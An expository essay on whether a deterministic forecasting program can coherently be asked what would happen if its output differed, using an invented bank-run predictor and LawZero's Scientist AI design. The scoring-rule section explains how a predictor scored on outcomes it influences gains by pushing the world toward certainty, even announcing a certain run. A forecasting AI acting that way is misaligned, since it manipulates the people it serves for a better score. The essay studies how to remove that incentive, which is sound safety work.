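# Counterfactuals about a deterministic predictor's own output

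## Forecasts that are part of the world they describe

A predictor is a program that takes data as input and returns a forecast, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, the price of wheat in June, or the odds that a borrower will default. Many forecasts don't affect what they forecast; announcing a chance of rain doesn't change whether it rains. But people act on forecasts, so when a forecast concerns something they can change, its announcement becomes one of the causes of the outcome. Finding out how much the announcement mattered requires asking what would have happened without it. Putting that question to the predictor means asking it what would happen if its own output were different, which is called a self-counterfactual. Several designs for safe forecasting AI depend on such questions, but it is less clear whether the questions make sense, because a program's code and data fully determine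 its output.

People have long observed that forecasts can alter what they describe. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) traces this idea to the logician John Venn, who remarked in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), illustrated it with a fictitious bank run. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only part in cash. If enough customers come to believe that it will fail and withdraw their money, the cash runs out and a sound bank fails within a day.

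There is also experimental evidence that forecasts can fulfill themselves. In a study published in 1968 and described by King and Mertens, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave every child in an elementary school an intelligence test. They told the teachers that the test could identify pupils who were about to "bloom" and gave them a list of names, about a fifth of the school, that they had in fact drawn at random. Eight months later, the children on the list had gained more on the same test than the others had. A later review warns against overstating the size of such effects. Forecasts can also defeat themselves. For example, if a program predicts a lot of crime in one district on a particular night, the police might send extra patrols there, and the offenders might stay home.

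The outcome depended on the forecast in some of these cases but would have come about anyway, by another route, in others. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had used the forecast, which King and Mertens concede can be hard to judge.

### The bank and its program

Suppose, as an invented example, that a program called F reads a bank's data every Monday and prints, on a public screen, the probability of a run on the bank that week. If the screen stays empty, the probability of a run is 0.10. If F prints a number p, the depositors read it and react, and the probability becomes

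r(p) = 0.05 + 0.8p.

The reaction function r gives the probability of the event for each forecast that F might publish. If the screen is empty, the probability is 0.10. Printing 0 reassures people and lowers the probability to 0.05, while printing 1 frightens nearly everyone and raises it to 0.85.

F's forecast is correct only if it equals the probability of a run after people have read it and reacted. A forecast with this property is called a fixed point. In a town that has read no forecast, the probability is 0.10, but if F prints 0.10, the probability becomes r(0.10) = 0.13. If F prints 0.13 instead, the probability becomes 0.154. Each further correction is smaller than the last, and the forecasts converge to the fixed point, 0.25, which solves p = 0.05 + 0.8p. This reaction function has exactly one fixed point, but others can have several.

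F prints 0.25, and the forecast is accurate. But the bank's manager can fairly complain that the risk would have been 0.10 if the screen had been empty, so displaying the forecast caused more than half of the risk.

### Facts that reasoning can settle

F is deterministic, which means it returns the same output whenever the code and the input are the same. Many AI systems use random numbers when they compose an answer, but a separate routine usually computes those numbers from a "seed". If the seed counts as part of the input, a system that works this way is deterministic too.

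Someone with a printout of F's code and this week's data could therefore work out by hand, without visiting the bank, that F returns 0.25. What F returns on that input is a logical fact because it follows from definitions and rules alone, just as it follows from the definition of a prime number that 17 is prime. Whether it is raining in Lisbon is an empirical fact, because somebody has to look to find out.

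People can be ignorant of both empirical and logical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an observer who knows what algorithm a computer is running but is unsure of its output. The observer may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss he did not see. Or he may know the input but not have worked out the output, which depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. More thinking can resolve only his uncertainty about π, which is an example of logical uncertainty.

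Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If one claim implies another, the laws of probability require the implied claim to be at least as probable. A true statement about a digit of π follows from "1 + 1 = 2", or from any other statement. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner who followed these laws perfectly would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum before doing any calculation.

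The bank example contains both kinds of fact. Which data the bank sent on Monday and whether the depositors queue on Wednesday are empirical facts, while it is a logical fact that F returns 0.25 on those data. Supposing that the bank had sent other data, or that the depositors had stayed calm, does not contradict arithmetic.

### Causal models and the "do" operation

The standard tool for working out "what would happen if" is the causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* dates the field to the statistics of the 1920s and especially to the biologist Sewall Wright. A model of this type has a list of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. Four variables are enough for the bank:

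- D, the bank's data, which come from outside the model;
- A, the value the program returns, with A = F(D);
- S, the content of the screen, with S = A;
- R, the probability of a run, with R = r(S) if the screen shows a number and R = 0.10 if it is blank.

The screen is F's output register, the physical place where the answer appears before anyone reads it. It is listed separately from A because the two can differ if the cable breaks, although they always agree in normal operation.

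To find out what an action would do in a causal model, we change one of the model's equations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl put this operation, written "do", at the centre of his account of causal models, as *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) explains. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as a substitution that replaces the variable's equation with one that sets it to a constant, and leaves every other equation unchanged. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this deletes the arrows that point into the variable. Its usual causes no longer affect it, but it still affects other variables as before.

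If a prankster tapes a card reading 0.60 over the screen, S = 0.60 replaces the equation S = A. The depositors react to what they see, so the probability of a run becomes 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.53. Everything upstream is unchanged, including the data and F's output of 0.25.

Setting a variable this way differs from observing it. An auditor who sees 0.60 and doesn't know about the card will infer that the bank's data look bad this week, because high numbers normally come from bad data. The prankster can infer nothing about the data from the number, because he put it there himself.

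### Why ask about a world without the forecast

The manager's complaint is one reason to ask F about the empty screen. AI safety researchers have another, which is about how to reward a forecaster.

The usual method is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports exactly the probability she believes. The Brier score is a common example. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; the forecaster's loss is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. If she believes that rain has a 30 percent chance, no report gives her a lower expected loss than 0.30. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast cannot influence the outcome, and for F it can. Calculating the expected loss for several possible printouts, with the depositors' reaction included, gives this:

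| F prints | Probability of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.114 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The accurate forecast, 0.25, does worse than either extreme. Printing 0 does best, even though the probability of a run is then 0.05 rather than 0. The Brier loss is low when the outcome is nearly certain and the forecast matches it, so a forecaster who can influence the outcome has an incentive to make it more certain.

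In this town the push is harmless, even beneficial, but it becomes harmful if the depositors are a little more nervous, with 0.15 in place of 0.05 in the reaction function. A printed 0 then has an expected loss of 0.15 and a printed 1 has an expected loss of 0.05, so the best-scoring forecast announces that a run is certain, and the announcement raises the probability of a run to 0.95.

The bank's case is not unusual. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper rule (one under which the honest report is the only best report), some reaction functions have a single fixed point but give a better score to another report. They also show that, if reaction functions vary smoothly and none has special weight, a best-scoring forecast short of complete certainty is almost never a fixed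 point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposes a class of rules that removes this incentive.

These results concern an expert who knows the reaction function and maximises the expected score, which not every predictor does. A program fitted only to records from years when nobody published its forecasts has never earned a better score by influencing an outcome. The worry is greater when the program is scored on events that its own answers have affected, or when it has learned to predict the effects of its answers.

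One remedy is to ask for the probability of a run in the world where nobody reads the answer, and to score the forecast only against that world. For the bank, the right answer is 0.10 whatever the predictor replies, because the depositors never see the reply. Some designs create that world by erasing the answer on randomly chosen occasions before anyone sees it. An official can use the no-effect forecast in private, but publishing it would make it wrong, because it describes a town that has not read it.

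LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a broader version of this approach. It is building a system called the Scientist AI around a predictor with no preferences about what happens in the world. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), an overview of the system, describes a dilemma. A predictor that ignores the effect of its own forecasts will make systematic errors, as F would if it printed 0.10, but one that accounts for the effect may have an incentive to choose forecasts that make themselves true. The paper's solution is to ask the predictor only hypothetical questions during training. Each question allows that the predictor may actually output something else, and asks "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q", for many values of q.

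F's answers to such questions would give the reaction function: 0.05 for q = 0, 0.25 for q = 0.25, and 0.85 for q = 1. A rule that ignores the consequences of forecasts could then select among those that would remain accurate once issued. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest selecting the one that commits least about the future, but they write that accurately evaluating these counterfactuals "remains an open problem".

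Part of the problem is a lack of data, since the depositors may never have seen a forecast of 0.60. Another part is what "if" means. F always returns 0.25 on Monday's data, so any question about a different q, or about an empty screen, supposes something false about F. "If F had printed nothing" could mean any of three things.

It could mean that F ran on Monday's data and returned 0.25, but a broken cable left the screen blank. Only S changes, and the probability of a run is 0.10. Engineers can also design a system to keep the predictor's output off the screen. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later technical paper from LawZero, describes a separate layer of software that can withhold what the predictor returns.

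It could mean that the bank installed a different program, G, last year, and that G returns a blank on data like Monday's. This involves no contradiction, because the blank is G's output, not F's. But the answer then depends on which program replaced F and why. If the bank chose G because its cash was running low, 0.10 is probably too optimistic.

The "if" clause could also mean that F, with its code unchanged, reads the same data and returns a blank. Such a clause contradicts a logical fact, as "if 17 were not prime" does, and the question that contains it is a logical counterfactual (some authors say "counterlogical"). Neither a broken cable nor a new program can bring this situation about, because the code and data that define the case already yield 0.25.

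## The argument that "the predictor says nothing" is a contradiction

If F keeps its code, reads Monday's data and nevertheless returns a blank, what is the probability of a run on the bank? There is an argument that this question has no informative answer:

1. F is deterministic, and its code and input stay the same.
2. What F returns on that input is therefore a logical fact.
3. "F returns nothing" contradicts that fact.
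4. A counterfactual with a contradictory "if" clause is empty, or else it is true whatever follows the "if" clause.

If all four premises hold, no reply to the bank's manager is better than any other. "The risk would have been 0.10" is as correct, or as meaningless, as "the risk would have been 0.85".

Decision theorists face the same difficulty with programs that choose actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a deterministic program in a deterministic environment selects exactly one action, and they ask how to construct a world in which it does something else. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes a program f that faces a problem x, where f(x) = b. To choose well, the program has to work out what would happen in the impossible case where f(x) = c. Topper thinks programs must consider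 such cases anyway, because nothing can pick the best option without comparing it with the others.

### How repeatable real systems are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, and the software usually picks the next token at random, with better odds for higher scores. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, so the same question should get the same answer.

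In practice, language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24 percent of repeated runs for gpt-4o-mini and about 9 percent for llama3.1-8b, also at temperature zero.

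The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

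But the server itself is repeatable, Thinking Machines Lab explains, because the model's calculation gives exactly the same results if exactly the same requests arrive together. When the researchers substituted routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a similar deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models.

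In a later experiment, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*) measured the effect of batching by itself. They ran a small Qwen model on a set of texts one at a time, repeated that run, and then ran the texts in batches of 32. The repeat run changed none of 32,640 token choices. Batching changed 62 of them, or 0.19 percent, and in every case the two leading tokens had almost tied. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, batching changed none. They conclude that the hardware follows one of a small set of arithmetic paths and that the variation isn't random noise.

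Even a rate of 0.19 percent can matter, because one changed token can alter everything after it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, running on Amazon's cloud service at temperature zero, varied across five trials with identical inputs. The causes it lists include this kind of cascade and the routing of requests to different types of hardware.

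So the first premise is false of many deployed systems if "input" means only the user's prompt, but close to true if it also covers the rest of the batch, the hardware and the software version. If F ran on a shared server, it might have returned 0.26 on Monday given the same data from the bank but different requests from other customers, and this would involve no contradiction. It might be hard to get a blank this way, though, since batching mostly changes the output when the top options are nearly tied. A busier server could also be a sign of trouble at the bank, if nervous depositors are causing the extra load.

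The bank's data could also have been different. Suppose F returns a blank whenever the bank's file arrives incomplete. "If F had returned nothing" could then mean "if the file had been incomplete", which makes the question answerable. But a bank that can't produce a complete set of accounts on Monday morning may be in difficulty, so the answer could be well above 0.10. The manager wanted to know how the forecast affected his bank, but this answer is about a bank with different accounts.

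### The program and the machine that runs it

It is a logical fact that F returns 0.25, but whether the computer in the bank's basement returned 0.25 last Monday is an empirical matter. A technician may have loaded an old version of the program, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in the memory.

"The predictor returned nothing" is ambiguous. If "the predictor" means the function F, the sentence contradicts a logical fact, but if it means the computer, the sentence describes a machine that failed to compute F, which is possible. Soares and Fallenstein similarly distinguish the physical output of an agent's hardware from the logical output of its algorithm.

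The question isn't contradictory if it is about the computer, but the reader still has to choose which fault leaves the output blank. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If the agent supposes that it takes the best action, it must infer that the rays have damaged it, and it would pay a significant sum for a reset, even though the damage has nothing to do with whether the action was good. The bank example raises the same difficulty if a power cut causes the blank. The power cut might also shut down every cash machine in town, which would give the depositors a reason to panic that didn't involve F.

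The manager needs a fault that empties the screen and touches nothing else. A register intervention stipulates exactly that.

### A stone that hovers

The argument might seem to prove too much. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature allow each event only one outcome, yet people can ask what would have happened otherwise and get sensible answers. A stone dropped from a tower has to fall, but "If the stone had hovered, the man below would have been safe" is easy to understand and surely true.

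The hovering stone is different because it violates the law of gravity, which is an empirical fact. A physicist can write down consistent equations in which gravity stops acting on the stone for three seconds, and then calculate what happens to the man. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a similar example of an ordinary hypothetical, in which the sun suddenly goes out.

F's output has no such law to suspend, and changing F's definition gives a different function. Topper calls the alternative output "physically and logically impossible", but these are separate obstacles. The stone's case involves physical impossibility, and people routinely reason about counterfactuals of that kind. The argument about F depends only on the logical impossibility.

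A causal model can hide the distinction. The model of the bank contains the equation A = F(D), and the mathematics allows us to replace it with "A = blank" and calculate that a run has a probability of 0.10. But the altered model describes a machine that has stopped computing F, rather than a world in which F returns a blank for Monday's data.

### When the "if" clause is impossible

The fourth premise comes from the standard philosophical account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed. They evaluate counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If the cable had broken, the depositors would have stayed calm" is true if the depositors stay calm in the worlds where the cable broke that are most like ours.

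If the "if" clause of a counterfactual is impossible, it is true in no possible world. The counterfactual then counts as true because nothing can make it false, much as "every unicorn in the bank has an account" is true of a bank with no unicorns. Philosophers call this view vacuism, and Timothy Williamson is its best-known recent defender. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates the oddity of this view with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. If he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but it seems false that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Vacuism makes both counterfactuals true.

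Classical logic gives the same result in a different way. Suppose that F returns a blank. Then the statement "F returns a blank or the bank fails on Tuesday" is true. But F returns 0.25, not a blank, so the bank fails on Tuesday. The same steps prove that the bank survives until Wednesday, that the screen turns green, or anything else. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that searches for proofs about its own behaviour takes the smaller of two banknotes because of reasoning like this.

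Many philosophers reject vacuism. In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) defend what they call the common-sense view, that some counterfactuals with impossible "if" clauses are true and others are false. Scientists seem to agree. *Scientific counterfactuals as make-believe* describes an experiment by Stuart and colleagues, who gave self-described biologists two counterfactuals of this kind and asked whether they were true or false, and why. The biologists' judgments did not depend on whether the "if" clause was possible. But the experiment is evidence about how scientists use such sentences, and a vacuist can reply that the scientists are mistaken about whether the sentences are true.

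Mathematicians also reason usefully from false assumptions. To prove that 17 is prime, one can suppose that it isn't. It would then be a product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and the smaller of the two could be at most 4, because 5 × 5 is more than 17. But 2, 3 and 4 don't divide 17, so the supposition is false. Each step is informative even though the supposition is impossible. Huang and Wen count proofs like this against vacuism, the view that every consequence of an impossible assumption is trivially true, because vacuism gives no way to distinguish the useful steps from absurd ones.

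A vacuist can fairly reply that the proof requires "if 17 weren't prime, it would have a divisor no greater than 4" to be true, and vacuism makes it true. The proof doesn't require any rival claim to be false, and it even ends by deriving two incompatible claims from the same assumption. But the manager needs one number for the risk to be right and all the others to be wrong.

Daniel Nolan proposes adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. In some impossible world, Hobbes squares the circle and people are surprised, and that world resembles ours more than one in which his success also cures sick children. Nolan also adds the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which every possible world is more like ours than any impossible world is. So to evaluate an ordinary counterfactual, such as what would have happened if the cable had broken, we still look only at possible worlds, and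 the usual rules of inference still apply.

We can still reason normally from some impossible suppositions. Huang and Wen's example is "if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal." On the usual view, gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but supposing otherwise doesn't lead to a contradiction in classical logic. They therefore separate worlds that violate only the essential nature of things from worlds that violate logic itself. In worlds that violate logic, their system assigns truth to each sentence separately, so "F returns a blank" could be true while "F returns a blank or the bank fails" is false.

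A world in which F returns a blank, while arithmetic and F's definition stay the same, is one of the worlds that violate logic. In an extended version of the system, Huang and Wen require that there always be at least one world to consult, so an impossible supposition no longer makes every conclusion true. But the system doesn't determine which world that should be, which is hard to decide in F's case.

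Suppose that F's last step compares the date on the file with the date on the computer's clock, returns a blank if they differ, and otherwise returns the forecast. On Monday the dates agree. A world where F returned a blank anyway could be one where the two dates were both equal and unequal, one where they were equal but F took the wrong branch, or one where the comparison worked but the forecast, 0.25, was a blank. Other programs may behave differently across these worlds. For example, if the bank's payment system compares dates in the same way, it might reject every payment in a world where equal dates are also unequal, and depositors would then have good reason to worry.

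Soares and Fallenstein ask, about deterministic programs in general, "which laws of logic, precisely, are violated" and what happens to other algorithms as a result. They aren't sure that these questions are meaningful. The work on impossible worlds therefore weakens the fourth premise by allowing some answers to be false, but it doesn't give the manager his number, because someone still has to supply a rule for choosing the world. Constructive theories of logical counterfactuals are attempts at such a rule.

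### Zero divided by zero

The same trouble appears in probability theory, where the usual way to suppose that something is true is to condition on it. The probability of a run, given that F returns a blank, is

P(run | blank) = P(run and blank) / P(blank).

Someone who is certain that F returns 0.25 assigns probability 0 to a blank. A run together with a blank can't be more probable than a blank, so its probability is also 0. The probability of a run given a blank is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant present this calculation for an agent that knows what it will do and tries to evaluate the actions it won't take.

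An ideal reasoner is in this position even without running F. The laws of probability require him to be as certain of F's output as he is of the code and the data (this is called logical omniscience), so from the start he assigns probability 0 to a blank output.

This affects the design of forecasting systems. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to approximate ideal probabilities, which they note may be exactly 0 or 1 for the output of computer code. For practical reasons, the trained predictor returns only numbers strictly between 0 and 1. It would still return a number for a question that supposes a false output. But if the ideal probability of the supposition is 0, the usual formula defines no correct value for that number to approximate.

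Another approach is to define conditional probabilities directly instead of as ratios. The philosopher Karl Popper developed a system of this kind, which lets us condition on possible events that have probability 0, such as a dart landing on one exact point. But if the condition is a contradiction, the system gives every statement probability 1, which is the numerical equivalent of vacuism.

A reasoner could also keep a little doubt. Suppose an engineer gives the machine two chances in a million of returning a blank on Monday. One chance is for a loose connection, which has nothing to do with the bank and leaves the risk of a run at 0.10. The other is for sabotage by a clerk who knows that the bank is short of cash, in which case the risk is 0.70. Given a blank, the engineer's probability of a run is

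0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.40.

A colleague agrees that the chance of a blank is two in a million but thinks that sabotage accounts for only a tenth of blanks. Her answer is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.16. The two engineers agree almost perfectly about what the machine will do, and they may never see a blank that could settle their dispute. Soares and Fallenstein make the general point that doubt about the output can remove the division by zero, but the answer may then depend on whatever would actually cause the unlikely output.

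Logical uncertainty is another source of doubt. Suppose an auditor has F's code and the week's list of transactions but hasn't added them up. He sees from the code that F returns a blank, as a request for human review, if withdrawals exceed deposits by more than a tenth. He thinks there is a 5 percent chance of that, so he can condition on a blank without dividing by zero.

But he learns that withdrawals were probably high, so a run becomes more likely. He has found out what a blank would indicate, but not how an empty screen would affect the depositors. Once he adds up the column and knows that F returns 0.25, a blank has probability 0 and the division fails again.

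### Which premise to give up

Deterministic programs compare options that they will not choose. A chess program evaluates dozens of moves before it plays one, and it never runs into a contradiction. For each move, it changes the position on a board in its memory and works out what the opponent could do next. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the program will select that move, so it doesn't require supposing that the program's code returns a different one.

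So the argument doesn't show that every question about a different output is senseless. It shows that one of the premises has to go, or that the question has to change. The main approaches differ over which:

| Approach | What it denies | What "F says nothing" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Register intervention | An empty screen requires F to return nothing | F returns 0.25, and something removes it before anyone reads it |
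| Injected randomness | Code and data alone settle what appears | A random draw leaves the screen blank on some Mondays |
| Logical uncertainty | The reasoner is already certain of F's output | F returns a blank, as far as someone who hasn't finished the calculation can tell |
| Theories of logical counterfactuals | A contradictory "if" clause has no informative consequences | F itself returns a blank, and a further rule determines what else changes |

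Bengio and colleagues build the first of these approaches into their notation. The output that the system releases has its own variable, separate from the predictor's answer, and one of that variable's values is a symbol for "no prediction".

A forecaster who looks for a fixed point can accept all four premises. He needs to know how the depositors would react to each number on the screen, and he can get that from the reaction function without supposing anything false about what F returns.

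## Setting the output register versus changing the algorithm

A forecast can be lost at several points between the program and the public, and what the bank's manager learns depends on where it is lost. In a causal graph of the route, F's code and Monday's data both have arrows to the answer that F computes. The answer has an arrow to the output register, which is the screen. The screen has an arrow to the depositors who read it, and they have an arrow to the outcome, either a run or a quiet week.

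A register intervention deletes the arrow from the answer to the screen and sets the screen to blank, or to some other number. The code, the data and the answer of 0.25 stay the same. In an algorithm intervention, we suppose that F itself returns a blank on Monday's data, then follow the consequences to the screen and to every other place where somebody runs F or predicts what it will return. In the town described so far, F's answer reaches people only through the screen, so both interventions give a risk of 0.10. The risks can differ if the answer also reaches people by another route.

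Setting the output register doesn't contradict any logical fact. If a cable comes loose, the screen is blank even though F still returns 0.25 on Monday's data, so we can suppose that the screen is blank without supposing that F returns nothing.

The intervention has to be on the screen itself, because the software between F and the screen is deterministic too. If that software turns 0.25 into the instruction "display 0.25", then it is a logical fact that it does so, and "the software produces a blank" is as contradictory as "F returns a blank". The screen is different because it is a physical object. However many layers of code come before it, arithmetic doesn't determine which of its pixels light up.

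Someone also has to decide which real event counts as "setting the screen to blank". Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that any causal model's predictions apply to the world only once we know which actions correspond to which interventions. To count, an action presumably has to change the chosen variable in the right way and leave other things alone. A cable that fails overnight probably qualifies, but the manager's order to switch off the screen might not, because his staff may talk about it.

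Even a loose cable may not give the manager what he wants. If depositors have seen a number every Monday for three years, an empty screen could frighten them more than 0.25 would. The figure of 0.10 applies to a town where nobody finds an empty screen remarkable. Supposing that there is no forecast this Monday is different from supposing that there is no forecasting at all, although the screen is blank in both cases.

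### LawZero's released answers

Bengio and colleagues at LawZero give the most developed formal treatment of register interventions on a predictor. They call the trained predictor Q and the released answer Q̃, which can be "no prediction". Q always returns a number, so the statement "no prediction was released" never conflicts with what Q returns.

The model of the world consists of statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", but not "Hello!" Released answers complicate this model because each time the system releases an answer, the release becomes a new fact that people can ask about. Releasing the answer to their question creates another such fact, and so on without end.

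Bengio and colleagues handle this by building the language in levels. The lowest level contains ordinary statements, such as "there is a run on the bank this week". Each further level adds statements about the released answer to every question that can already be expressed, one binary digit at a time. For example, if the system releases F's forecast of 0.25, which is 0.01 in binary, the statement "the second binary digit of the released answer to 'how likely is a run?' is 1" is true. At the next level, one can ask how likely a run is if that digit is 1, and then make statements about the released answer to that question. The full language contains all the levels. Each added statement concerns a question from a lower level, so no statement is about the answer to a question that contains it.

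Bengio and colleagues also allow only causal models in which released answers do not cause the predictor's training data. They class the training data, and anything that could have caused them, as past, and the released answers as future. They then require that adding "do(Q̃ = q)" to a question change only the predictor's beliefs about the future.

Suppose a predictor of this kind takes over F's job, and its training data include last month's withdrawals. If a question adds that the system releases 0.60, the probability of a run should become 0.53, because the depositors will read the number. But the predictor's estimate of last month's withdrawals should not change. The requirement rules out inferring bad data from a high number, as the auditor does.

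The "do" also avoids the division by zero that comes from conditioning on a blank. An intervention replaces the rule that determines the release, so the prior probability of a blank doesn't matter.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor's training target is unambiguous, even though some reaction functions have several fixed points or none. The target for a question is the probability that follows from a fixed prior and a fixed set of data, which is one number as long as the question's condition has a probability above zero. The effects of releasing an answer are things to predict. If somebody records them, they can enter the data for a future training run, but they don't change the target of the current one.

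The bank example shows why this is plausible. The question "How likely is a run if the screen shows 0.60?" has a single answer, and would still have one if the reaction function had three fixed points. There is more than one candidate forecast only when somebody has to choose which one to publish, and in LawZero's design separate software makes that choice.

But Bengio and colleagues point out a gap in the formal argument. An expression such as "do(Q̃ = q)" is not a statement in their language, so questions that contain one are "not part of our model as defined". They sketch a repair that adds a variable recording how the released answer responds to its causes, and treats an intervention as ordinary conditioning on that variable. This would require making causal rules basic objects of the language and including the definition of a causal model in the level-by-level construction, which they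 leave for later work.

The formula that makes the target unique covers only questions without a "do", but register interventions need questions with one. Extending the formula looks feasible, because each causal model implies a definite answer to "what if the system released 0.60?", and averaging those answers, weighted by each model's probability, would give a single number. The weights would need some care, because several causal models can be true at once in this framework.

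### Interventions inside a running program

F writes many values to memory before its answer finally appears on the screen, and an intervention could fix any of them. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, define an intervention as an operation that turns a program into a new one, which first sets certain memory cells to chosen values and then runs the old program while ignoring any attempt to write to those cells. Icard had given the same definition earlier in *From Programs to Causal Models*.

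Applying the definition to the cell that holds F's forecast gives a program that runs all of F's computation, including the instruction to store 0.25, but ends with the cell blank. This is not a contradiction, because the modified program is no longer F.

The definition also shows that the register intervention assumes F never reads its own register. Ibeling and Icard give a short routine that tests whether something is holding a cell fixed. The program saves the cell's value, flips the cell, checks whether it changed, and flips it back. It can then follow entirely different instructions depending on the result. Suppose F checks whether the screen has accepted the forecast and, if it hasn't, sends an error report to a mailing list that includes a journalist. A dead screen could then start a run on the bank by itself. The bank's graph would need an arrow from the screen back to the computer.

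An intervention can matter even when it fixes a variable at the value it would have had anyway, as *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) notes. In Ibeling and Icard's example, Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, and each will help him only if the other isn't already doing so. When Alf gets into trouble, both neighbours look, see nobody, and start getting ready, so both go. But if we fix from the start that Bea is going, Cam sees her and stays at home. Bea goes in both cases, but the intervention lets Cam see this earlier.

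In the usual causal models this can't happen, since fixing a variable at its actual value changes nothing else. Ibeling and Icard accept that giving each variable a time would remove the example, but they think always requiring this is too strict. The times matter in the bank example. If the screen is going to show 0.25 at nine on Monday, taping a card that reads 0.25 over it at nine makes no difference, but taping the card there on Saturday gives the depositors the weekend to worry.

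In *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026) give each variable a value at every step of a computation, and an intervention fixes a variable at one chosen step. They prove that such models, with an unlimited supply of variables, can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They suggest, for example, using the models to study faults in which a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. An engineer could flip each bit at each step in the model to find out which flips change the result.

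As future work, Gladyshev and colleagues propose "structure interventions", which rewrite the rule that produces a value. If a variable's rule sets it to 1 at every step, ordinary interventions can hold it at 0 for any finite number of steps, but it returns to 1 at the next one. Rewriting the rule can keep it at 0 permanently. They compare this to a software patch.

For the bank, the difference is between blanking the screen this Monday and patching F to return a blank on data like Monday's. The patch will also blank the screen the next time such data arrive, but only on the machine where someone installs it. Another machine running the original F still returns 0.25.

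### The answer and the rule behind it

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents a decision and the rule that produces it as separate nodes. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has one extra cause, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule.

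We can think of F's rule as a table of what F returns for every possible data file. Setting Monday's answer deletes the arrows into that answer but doesn't change the table, whereas setting the rule changes the table and, as a result, Monday's answer.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which gives an earlier version of these graphs, adds arrows from the other mechanisms to the decision rules, because people usually choose a rule based on how the game works. The bank's programmers may have done the same. Suppose the depositors become more nervous, and the reaction function becomes 0.15 + 0.8p. If F's rule stays the same, F prints 0.25 and the risk is 0.35. If the programmers refit F to the new depositors, it prints 0.75, the new fixed point, and the risk is 0.75. The question "What if the depositors were more nervous?" therefore has two answers, and the graph shows that the choice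 between them depends on whether F's rule responds to the depositors' behaviour.

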